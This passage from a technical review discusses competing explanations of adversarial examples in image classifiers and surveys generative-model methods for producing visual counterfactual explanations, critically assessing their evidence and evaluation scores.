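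A classifier can thus become fragile with almost no loss of accuracy, and the changes that fool it move images away from the data. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, the strongest adversarial examples appeared when they relaxed regularisation, the penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training set. They warn that a flat boundary is a severe simplification of a deep network's boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, removes the boundary's tilt. This would explain why, after stronger adversarial training, new adversarial examples lie closer to their projections onto the image manifold.

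Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, replace the tilted plane with a dimpled boundary. In a simplified picture, real images are points on a horizontal sheet, with pictures of cats and of guacamole scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below each cat and just above each bowl of guacamole. This avoids the winding path that an upright boundary would have to take between them. The network labels everything above the boundary "cat", so raising a picture of guacamole slightly off the sheet is enough to change its label to "cat", although it looks no more like one.

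They saw both phases in small networks with two or three inputs, where the boundary can be drawn. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. It dropped during the first few passes through the training set and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But an average distance doesn't reveal the boundary's shape, so the dimples remain a conjecture for photographs.

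### Measured directions

Shamir and colleagues also tested the directions of adversarial changes. They approximated the manifold around each image by the directions in which an autoencoder's output can vary, then searched for adversarial examples without restriction, only along those directions, and only at right angles to them. The table gives the length of the restricted changes as a multiple of the unrestricted ones. The last column gives √(D/d), roughly the multiple to expect along the manifold if the classifier were equally sensitive in every direction.

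| Images | Dimension of the surface, out of D | Off the surface only | Along the surface only | Along the surface, equal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Keeping the search off the surface barely hinders it, which supports the claim about location. But the dimpled manifold model also predicts that networks become especially sensitive at right angles to the surface, and the table gives little support for that prediction. Even if a network were equally sensitive in every direction, a search restricted to 16 of 784 directions would have to go farther because it has fewer directions to use. On MNIST and ImageNet, the classifiers were more sensitive along the surface than equal sensitivity would imply. They were less sensitive than that only on CIFAR-10.

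The surface is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, about 26 times the length of the average adversarial change. They also report a mean squared error that implies a much smaller distance, but even that distance is longer than the adversarial change. The measurement therefore depends on the surface having the right directions at a point some distance from the photograph.

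Stutz and colleagues avoided this problem by making a collection of images whose manifold they knew. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates. To project an altered image onto the manifold, they searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that reproduced it best, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. For adversarial examples, the search almost always returned the original image. The adversarial example was therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original image, which means the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold more crudely with a surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

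This is good evidence that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, at least for simple images. It is weak evidence about the cause, because random noise is also nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. In Shamir and colleagues' figures, about 7.4% of the squared length of an adversarial change lay along the manifold for MNIST, 3.2% for CIFAR-10 and 3.3% for ImageNet. The expected shares for random noise are 2.0%, 4.2% and 2.4%, so on MNIST and ImageNet noise takes an image slightly farther off the manifold than an adversarial change of the same length.

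Yet random noise does little harm. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with the two halves of MNIST, the three networks misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of clean test digits and 2.2% to 2.6% of digits with random noise. Adversarial changes of about the same length made each network misclassify every digit. Since the distances from the surface are practically equal, distance alone cannot explain the difference in error rates.

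Tanay and Griffin answer that a random direction in a space of many dimensions is very unlikely to point towards a nearby decision boundary, so noise can move an image off the surface without moving it across the boundary. On this view, leaving the surface makes errors possible, because the training images do not determine the classifier's answers there, but whether an error occurs depends on the direction. This position is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they are off the surface.

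### Errors among possible images

If adversarial errors occurred only off the manifold, a search confined to it would find none. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests this on data whose support is known exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

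They then searched for errors while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors are adversarial examples in every sense except that they lie on the data manifold.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

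Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, and even a cap that contains very little of the sphere reaches almost that far. With n = 500, errors on 1% of the sphere put a typical point within about 0.10 of an error, and errors on one point in ten million still put it within about 0.23. The theorem holds for any classifier, whatever its design.

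A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It multiplies the square of each of 500 coordinates by a coefficient and adds up the results. It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although most of its coefficients were outside this range. On a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. A search can find a point that the network misclassifies because the point's largest coordinates are multiplied by coefficients that are wrong in the same direction.

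Unlike the set of photographs, each sphere has only one direction leading off it, because it has dimension 499 in a space of 500. The experiment shows that adversarial errors need not lie off the manifold, but not how often they lie on it when thousands of directions lead away from a thin surface. Gilmer and colleagues also found that the theorem does not explain the fragility of real classifiers. On MNIST, they found a region that contains 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network got only 0.7% of digits wrong, yet its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average, much closer than its error rate required.

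Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold adversarial examples by altering the code from which a decoder makes an image, rather than the image itself. They required the result to stay in its original class. For the FONTS collection they had the true decoder. For the others they trained a separate generative model on each class, so that an altered 8 would remain an 8. Such adversarial examples exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones and require larger changes in pixel values. A viewer can also make sense of the changes, which include removing the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover.

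Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on new images. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training-set size. With more training images, the networks made fewer errors on test images and the on-manifold search succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary search hardly changed. The two kinds of adversarial example therefore seem to have different causes, and only the off-manifold kind is peculiar. The evidence is strongest for letters and digits. On photographs of faces, the generative models were too poor to follow the manifold closely, and most of the supposedly on-manifold images were not very realistic.

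### Faint patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the photographs themselves, which they call non-robust features. These patterns predict the label very well, but people do not perceive them, and a tiny change to the photograph can destroy or reverse them.

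The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" can be simplified to two classes, cats and guacamole. The researchers used a network that tells the two apart to turn every training picture into an adversarial example of the opposite class, and gave each picture the label that the network now assigned. Pictures that looked like cats were therefore labelled "guacamole", and the reverse. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels. It had good accuracy and labelled a large share of the cats as cats, although one would expect this training to make it get nearly every photograph wrong.

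Only the faint change in each new training picture matched the new label. Learning from these changes helped the second network classify unaltered photographs, so those photographs seem to contain the same sort of pattern. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images, and ordinary training then produced a network with good robustness.

If this is right, adversarial examples may lie outside the set of real images without that being the reason they are misclassified. For example, cameras may never produce a photograph of a dog with a faint pattern that normally accompanies cats. But the classifier labels this image a cat because it has correctly learned that the pattern goes with cats, and it gives the pattern more weight than the dog's shape. The error would not come from a lack of training images in that part of pixel space.

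Shamir and colleagues interpret the same experiment using their dented sheet. The altered cats lie below the sheet and are labelled "guacamole", while the altered guacamole lies above it and is labelled "cat". A boundary that fits these labels has to pass above the altered cats and below the altered guacamole, which is roughly where the first network's boundary was. The second network therefore ends up with much the same boundary and classifies the original pictures much as the first did. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible and associate non-robust features with the directions that lead off the manifold.

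The accounts differ in how well they explain why one network's adversarial examples fool another. Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model. Predictive patterns in the photographs would explain it, because any network trained on similar photographs would tend to learn them. Whether these patterns count as features is still disputed, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are really useful.

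### How much of pixel space counts as a cat

The explanations so far concern the neighbourhood of the photographs, but one can also consider the whole region of pixel space that a classifier assigns to a class. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, points out that in a ball of radius R in D dimensions, a random point lies on average only R/(D + 1) from the surface, because nearly all the volume is near the outside. In other shapes of equal volume, random points are on average even closer to the edge. If the region for "cat" extends in all 3,072 directions, almost every point in it is very near its boundary. But this applies to points drawn uniformly from the region. Photographs fill a negligible part of its volume, so they could all lie deep inside.

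Salvatore and colleagues measured such regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 90%. Using the search that turns static into "cats", they collected as many as a million members of each region and estimated its dimension in two ways. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

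where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours and, like other methods of this kind, gives values that are too low when the dimension is high.

| Set of images | D | Participation ratio | Estimate from neighbours |
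|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| What an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepts as one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| What the most robust CIFAR-10 networks accept | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| What CLIP accepts as "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
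| What CLIP accepts as a description of such a scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The images that the network accepts as cats vary in nearly every direction, while real photographs of cats vary mainly in about ten. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject, which they call "exponential misalignment". They propose that this causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills so much of pixel space passes close to every image, including every photograph of a dog. This explanation applies equally to images on and off the data manifold.

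CLIP is a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Salvatore and colleagues accepted an image if its score was at least 0.6. As a control, they repeated the measurement with a string of random letters in place of a description. The region of accepted images had almost the same dimension for the random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both regions looked like static. Such enormous regions are therefore not specific to meaningful concepts, and their dimension cannot be used to tell what the network has learned about bedrooms. The 0.6 threshold also excludes typical photographs of the thing described, because a real photograph scores only about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat".

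To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues calculate how far a random array x is from a randomly placed, flat, d-dimensional ellipsoid. In each direction, the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6. The D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid contribute all of this to the squared distance. The d directions along it contribute only what lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge:

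average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, and the last term counts as zero when R is larger than √(d/6). For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction, with radii chosen to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's region. This trend matches their prediction, but a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, and an adversary who can shift each value by 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.74. Such an adversary could not reach the ellipsoids, so the formula does not explain how small adversarial changes are.

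Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks that differ in robustness. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and random static was farther from those regions. A smaller comparison of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few images sampled from the regions looked like the right animal. In a network that withstood the standard attacks on 71.1% of test images, recognisable pictures of a deer, a dog and a horse came from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

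The comparison is suggestive, but the sampling method weakens it. Each search starts from static and stops at the threshold, so samples that needed only a small change are still almost static and have about the same participation ratio. A million arrays of pure static would give about 3,063 by the same formula, so a result of 3,060 mainly shows that nearly every array of static is very close to one the network classifies as "cat". This is an important fact about the network, but it concerns distance. Under this method, short distances give a high participation ratio whatever the region's shape, so the correlation between them is not independent support for the theory.

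If a network's output changes continuously, any image that it calls a cat with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of images for which this is still true. The region made up of all such images therefore has dimension 3,072 by the strict definition, for robust networks as well as fragile ones. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. A thin thread that winds through 100 directions can have a ratio of 100, while a solid body that is long in one direction and narrow in all the others can have a ratio close to 1. This is one reason the two estimates differ so much (3,060 against 500). Another is that the estimate from neighbours was still rising when the samples ran out at a million.

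The comparison represents human perception only through the photographs in CIFAR-10, which do not include everything a person would call a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings and in very grainy pictures, and grain alone adds variation in all 3,072 directions. A fair comparison would set the arrays that people confidently accept against those that the network confidently accepts. People would undoubtedly reject the static that the network accepts, so the mismatch is real, but the figures of 10 and 3,060 do not measure it on a common scale.

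The direction of cause is also unclear, because none of the networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its regions. Adversarial training may make a network robust and thereby push static farther from its regions. One network with 43.2% robust accuracy still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become much more robust on average while some of its regions hardly shrink by this measure.

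### Moving images back towards the data

One defence based on the claim about cause is to project every input onto the set of real images and then classify the result. PixelDefend (2017) and Defense-GAN (2018) are both based on the assumption that adversarial examples lie outside this set. PixelDefend uses an autoregressive density model to look for a more probable image near the input. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a GAN can produce. Diffusion purification (2022) adds noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope that this also removes the adversarial change.

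The early results looked good, but researchers had often tested with adversarial examples that did not take full account of the projection. A projection followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, and its decision boundary can also lie close to photographs. When evaluators tested the two steps as one system, the early methods proved much less robust. Stutz and colleagues wrote in 2018 that specialised attacks had broken many defences, and that in one broad re-examination only adversarial training had proved effective. Stricter tests of diffusion purification have likewise found less robustness than the first evaluations did, partly because its randomness and many steps make it easy to mistake the results of a weak test for evidence of a strong defence.

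Each method is also limited by its model of real images. A GAN cannot reproduce every photograph, so Defense-GAN alters harmless inputs too. Diffusion purification must add enough noise to hide the adversarial change, but that much noise also hides fine detail, which the model then replaces with invented detail. Even if purification restores the correct label, that would not prove that the classifier failed because the image was off the manifold. The noise also hides the faint predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, so purification would help under their theory too.

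In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues wrote that researchers had neither agreed on an explanation of adversarial examples nor found a strong universal defence. They described adversarial training as the dominant approach and diffusion purification as a notable alternative. The leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, combine adversarial training with extra training images from diffusion models or with a penalty on answers that change when an image is altered slightly. Generative models have thus helped robustness more by supplying training images than by repairing images just before a network classifies them.

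## Making counterfactual images that stay close to real ones

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a woman "blond", and we want to know what would have to change for the label to become "not blond". The photograph is from CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 pictures of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. Changing the pixels along the classifier's gradient produces an adversarial example, in which the label changes but the woman's hair looks as fair as before. A useful counterfactual would show what the classifier relied on. This could be hair colour, but it could also be lipstick or the lack of a beard, if these were correlated with fair hair in the training photographs. To avoid adversarial examples, most current methods use a generative model to make or filter every change.

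### Searching among a generator's codes

REVISE, a method that Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, keeps the two-part objective of Wachter and colleagues but searches over codes instead of inputs. The encoder of a VAE turns the input x into a code z. Small gradient steps on z then reduce

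ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · c(x, G(z))

until the classifier f gives the wanted answer y′. Here G is the decoder, ℓ is the classification error and c is a distance between inputs. Applied to the blond woman, REVISE could not alter pixels one by one, because every picture it considers comes out of the decoder. If the decoder makes only plausible faces, the search has only plausible faces to choose from.

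That condition is hard to meet even for tabular data. When Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit records, one client's counterfactual had a highest bill of 1,549 over the last six months and a most recent bill of 2,060. The decoder had learned roughly which values occur together, but not that the highest bill can't be smaller than the latest one.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, drop the distance term and use a normalizing flow g as the generator. They start from the exact code of the photograph and repeat

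z ← z + λ · ∂f_t(g(z))/∂z

until f_t, the probability of the target class, passes a threshold. The step size is λ, and closeness to the original comes only from starting there and stopping early.

If J is the Jacobian of g, then by the chain rule a small gradient step in latent space changes the image by about λ·J·Jᵀ·∇f_t, whereas a gradient step in pixel space changes it by λ·∇f_t. Suppose a picture has only two directions, one along the data manifold and one off it, and a unit change in the latent code moves the picture by 1 along the manifold but by only 0.01 off it, because the data vary little in that direction. Suppose also that the classifier is ten times as sensitive off the manifold as along it. A step in pixel space then moves the picture 10 units off the manifold for every unit along it. A step in latent space moves it only 0.001 units off for every unit along, because J·Jᵀ reduces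 the off-manifold share by a factor of 10,000.

Adversarial examples are still possible with a flow, because it is invertible on all of pixel space and so gives every array a code. In the small example, a faint change of 0.05 off the manifold moves the code by 5, when codes typically have a standard deviation of 1. Dombrowski and colleagues found this effect on CelebA. Adversarial examples were indistinguishable from originals and counterfactuals in their pixel distance to the training images, but their codes were farther from the training images' codes. This supports the view that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, although random noise would also move a code a long way if the flow compresses the data this strongly.

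In their illustration, an adversarial example and a counterfactual both change an image's classification from "not blond" to "blond", with a probability of about 0.99. The adversarial change looks like unstructured noise, and only the counterfactual visibly changes the person. Unlike the adversarial examples, the counterfactuals also changed the answers of simple classifiers that the search had not used.

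Flows need a great deal of memory for large images, because every layer has as many dimensions as the image. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also use autoencoders and GANs, which have shorter codes but no exact inverse. The woman's photograph may have no exact code, so her face can change before the search begins. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) ran the same kind of latent ascent on CelebA with the GAN StyleGAN3. For some photographs, the projection into latent space had already altered the person's profile, eyes or hair. Comparing the counterfactual with the original photograph would count these errors as part of the explanation.

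Even with a perfect generator, the search can end in an adversarial example, because classifiers also make mistakes on images that lie on the manifold. The search moves in the direction that raises the target probability fastest and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. If the classifier misjudges one unusual but possible arrangement of fair curls, the search may return an image with those curls.

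### Filtering the gradient through noise

Diffusion models have replaced GANs and VAEs in many of these methods. They start by noising the photograph x:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. With a = 0.64, for example, the photograph keeps 80% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. The model then denoises the result in steps. To steer it towards a label y, one can use Bayes' rule, which splits the score of the images with that label into two parts:

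∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The denoiser supplies the first part, which pulls towards probable images, and a classifier supplies the second.

Oueslati and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier is unreliable on noisy images. DiME avoids this problem by estimating the clean image at every step and applying the classifier to that estimate, which takes about 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual. DVCE, published by Augustin and colleagues in 2022, steers a single denoising run. It penalises distance from the original image and combines the classifier's gradient with that of a robust classifier, using a projection that limits the angle between the two gradients.

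ACE (Jeanneret and colleagues, 2023) runs an adversarial attack, but at every iteration it adds noise to the current picture and denoises it before passing it to the classifier. If d is the denoising function and J_d is its Jacobian, the gradient that reaches the picture is J_dᵀ·∇f. For one denoising step on Gaussian data, an ideal denoiser at noise variance t keeps a fraction v/(v + t) of any change in a direction where the data have variance v, and so keeps the same fraction of the gradient in that direction.

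| Variance of the data in this direction | Kept at noise variance 0.0001 | Kept at 0.01 | Kept at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as hair colour) | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.01 (such as the shape of an eyelid) | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.0001 (such as a faint pattern) | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

Weak noise leaves half of the faint pattern in place, so the result can be adversarial. Strong noise removes the pattern but, as in diffusion purification, also removes real detail, so a full denoising run can return a realistic picture of a different dark-haired woman. A middle level works well only if the unwanted changes are much fainter than the details worth keeping. ACE recovers some of the lost detail with RePaint, a procedure that restores the original pixels wherever the counterfactual hardly differs from them and lets the diffusion model blend the border.

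A similar trade-off applies to how strongly the classifier steers the image. Oueslati and colleagues increased this strength in a version of DVCE that works on codes until the smile classifier's output changed for every face. At that setting, a measure of unrealism rose above 24, about twice its value at a moderate setting, and some of the faces had glowing teeth.

### Exchanging one label for another

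*LeapFactual* uses flow matching to train a network that carries codes between two distributions, and doesn't follow the classifier's gradient. Each training example pairs a random Gaussian point z₀ with the code z₁ of an image that the classifier puts in class c. The network receives a point on the line between them, its position t along the line, and the class, and learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀. Following the learned velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 turns Gaussian noise into codes of class c, and following them backwards does the reverse.

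For the blond woman, the method runs backwards with the label "blond", which removes information about that label from her image's code, then forwards with the label "not blond". A full run in each direction would replace everything related to the label, so the method takes many partial steps and can stop when the classifier's prediction changes. An optional second stage continues past that point to reach images more typical of the target class.

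The second stage makes counterfactuals more useful as training data. A classifier of galaxy shapes trained on 20% of the available photographs was 81.1% accurate. Adding counterfactuals made by stopping as soon as the answer changed, labelled with the target class, lowered accuracy to 79.7%, presumably because many of them did not belong to that class. Adding counterfactuals from the second stage instead raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the photographs gave 85.3%.

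Since the method needs only labels, it could in principle explain a person's decisions. In a test on faces, CLIP stood in for human annotators and labelled each face as smiling or not. Five partial steps changed the label for 70.6% of faces, and twenty steps for 99.3%. Going from five steps to twenty raised the LPIPS distance from the original only from 0.149 to 0.180, while the distance between two random faces is 0.555.

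But the method can't separate the features the classifier uses from others that go with the label. After an exact backward run, the codes follow the same Gaussian for every class, so they contain no information about the class. Suppose that 5% of the "blond" faces and half of the "not blond" faces are men. A complete exchange has to make half of the converted blond faces men, so it would turn at least 45% of the blond faces from women into men, even if the classifier used only hair. Partial steps reduce this effect, but they still don't separate the features the classifier uses from the rest.

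### A path measured by robust features

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, or PCG, the method of Zaher and colleagues, returns to searching a GAN's latent space but changes the measure of distance. It takes the activations h₁, h₂ and so on of several layers of a robust classifier and measures a small change to an image by how much it changes them:

G_R(x) = Σ w_k · J_k(x)ᵀ J_k(x)

where J_k is the Jacobian of h_k, and w_k is one divided by the number of activations in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. The pullback of G_R through the generator gives the length of a path between codes.

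The search has two phases. For the blond woman, it would begin with a straight chain of codes from hers to that of some arbitrary person without blond hair. In the first phase both ends stay fixed, and the points between them move until the path is as short as possible in robust features. The second phase releases the far end and minimises

E_robust + λ · ℓ(f(g(z_T)), y′)

where E_robust is the energy of the path (half the sum of its squared steps, suitably scaled), z_T is the code at the far end, and λ grows over time. At intervals the method looks along the path for images that the classifier already calls "not blond", makes the one nearest to the original the new end, and fills in the shortened path with new points. The end thus moves from the stranger's face towards the woman's while keeping its label.

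Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with earlier latent searches on images of animals, faces and plant leaves. RSGD and RSGD-C, which Pegios and colleagues published in 2024, take steps shaped by a pullback metric. The metric is based on pixels in RSGD and on an ordinary classifier's features in RSGD-C. Lower numbers in the table mean the counterfactual is closer to the original.

| Method | Animals: pixels | Animals: robust features | Faces: pixels | Faces: robust features | Leaves: pixels | Leaves: robust features |
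|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.32 | 2.78 | 0.38 | 2.87 |
| Latent ascent, no distance term | 1.49 | 2.90 | 0.96 | 2.86 | 0.94 | 3.01 |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.84 | 2.41 | 0.82 | 2.28 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.93 | 2.11 | 0.86 | 2.03 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

REVISE has the smallest pixel distance and PCG has by far the smallest robust-feature distance, but each method minimises the distance on which it does best. The robust-feature measurement uses a different robust network from the search, which makes the comparison fairer, though it still tests PCG on the kind of distance it was built to minimise. It also applies the metric at the original image to the whole change, an approximation meant for smaller changes than turning a cat into a dog. On the animal images, PCG also had the best FID (8.3, against 12.7 for the next best method)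 and the smallest LPIPS distance (0.24 against 0.59). It changed the classifier's answer for 95% of images, compared with 98% for REVISE.

Zaher and colleagues say that the robust metric penalises brittle directions, but it seems unlikely to do this alone. A robust network's features respond little to faint adversarial changes, so those changes are short by this measure too, and the minimum of the objective could still be an adversarial example. The starting point probably provides much of the protection, since the search begins at a real image from the target class and moves back towards the original. Zaher and colleagues call this initialisation critical.

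They describe the REVISE images in their comparison as close to the originals but adversarial. Yet REVISE's average LPIPS distance on animals was 0.85, well above the 0.555 that *LeapFactual* gives for unrelated faces. The comparison is rough because versions of LPIPS differ and the images show different subjects, but a distance this large suggests that many of the failures were visible distortions.

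### Whether the smallest change is the right one

PCG improves the measure of distance but still aims to minimise it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the smallest change along the manifold is the wrong target. One of their reasons is that a classifier's output has small local irregularities even among realistic images. The nearest crossing of the decision boundary is likely to result from one of these irregularities, so it reveals little about how the classifier behaves in general.

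They also argue that a small change can be harder to understand than a large one. Suppose that a face can be changed in 100 separate ways, each of which keeps it plausible and lowers the "blond" score equally, and that the classifier's answer flips when the changes add up to 1. Changing all of them by 0.01 has a length of √(100 · 0.01²) = 0.1, while changing only the hair, by 1, has a length of 1. The shortest solution is therefore a faint mixture of all 100 changes, and the one that a person could understand is ten times as long. One picture is also not enough if the classifier has several grounds for its answer. They would rather have a poor picture that exposes the classifier's real grounds than a beautiful one that doesn't.

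Their alternative, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), first trains a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs on altered, blended and adversarial images. This student network's output is smoother, and SCE follows its gradient, filtered through a diffusion model as in ACE. RePaint undoes unneeded changes at every step instead of only at the end. The search stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. SCE then searches for another counterfactual, blocking the changes it has already used.

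In the blond task, this procedure found two ways to change the classifier's prediction. One darkened the hair, and the other altered features associated with being male or female, such as by adding a beard. The classifier had evidently learned to use a person's apparent sex as evidence of hair colour. A method that returned only the nearest dark-haired version of each woman would have missed this.

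| Method, blond task | Answers changed | Of these, also changed for a check network | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 72.3 | 51.9 |
| FastDiME (a faster DiME) | 75.0% | 52.3% | 72.2 | 39.2 |
| SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 79.3 | 75.5 |

The check network is another imitation of the classifier, trained from a different random start. A change that exploits a quirk of the original's weights should not flip the check network's prediction. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all photographs with a change that flipped both networks' predictions: 89% for SCE, 59% for DiME, 41% for ACE and 39% for FastDiME. This test favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches with an imitation of the same classifier. On the smile task, ACE had higher rates than SCE, at 99% and 98% against 81% and 92.6%.

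Bender and colleagues also removed the parts of SCE one at a time, on artificial pictures of a square against a plain background. Without smoothing, SCE changed the answer for only 2% of pictures. Without the diffusion model, it changed 48.5%, but the check network agreed with only 41.4% of those changes, compared with 96.1% for the full method. Staying near real images was therefore necessary for good results, as the older methods assume, but far from sufficient.

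Smoothing can, in principle, hide part of how the classifier works. If the classifier relies on faint patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue ordinary networks do, a student trained to resist those patterns will steer the search away from them. The result is then faithful only to the classifier's broad behaviour.

### Deciding in advance what may change

Recent methods try to control the meaning of a change as well as its size. C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model's denoiser. To change the woman's hair, a user sets the concept "blond" from 1 to 0. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the altered concepts (ε_new) and once with the concepts it infers from the picture itself (ε_own), and exaggerates the difference:

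(1 + w) · ε_new − w · ε_own

where w is the strength of the edit. A classifier's gradient marks the regions that matter for the concept, and outside them the method pulls the picture back to the original. When Oueslati and colleagues added smiles to faces, C-VCE altered pixels 31% less on average than the version of DVCE that works on codes, while changing 97.9% of the answers instead of 99.8%. A face detector failed on 2.4% of its pictures, compared with 3.8%.

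They also tried using both methods to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA. The DVCE version succeeded in 75% of cases by the classifier's count, often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE succeeded in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues see C-VCE's low rate as a sign that it respects the data. For the blond classifier, this could be a handicap, since a woman with a beard and unchanged fair hair, now labelled "not blond", would be very clear evidence of what the classifier had learned. C-VCE also takes the content of its edit from the diffusion model's representation of "not blond", so the classifier influences where the edit goes but has little effect on what it contains.

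CECAS takes a causal approach to the same problem. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, train a VAE to split the classifier's internal features into factors that determine the label and "spurious" factors that only accompany it. Their search resembles ACE but adds a penalty for changing the spurious factors. They added this penalty partly because ACE, when asked to make young women look old, sometimes put dark patches on their chins. They trace these patches to the association between beards and age among the men in the data.

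As Qiao and colleagues raised the penalty on the smile task, the share of changed answers fell steadily. They infer that many of the earlier successes had used spurious shortcuts. If so, the classifier uses those shortcuts, and suppressing them shows how the label ought to change. That helps someone who wants advice on looking older, but someone checking the classifier for faults needs to see the dark patches.

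### What the scores reward

The most common score is the flip rate, the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes. Adversarial examples also change the answer, so researchers add measures of closeness and realism. Pixel distance and LPIPS are lowest when the image hasn't visibly changed, so a method can score well on them by changing very little. In *LeapFactual*'s results for smiles, the settings that changed fewer answers also had smaller distances. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), an older method, DiffSCM, preserved the identity of handwritten digits best of all the methods compared because it barely made the requested change.

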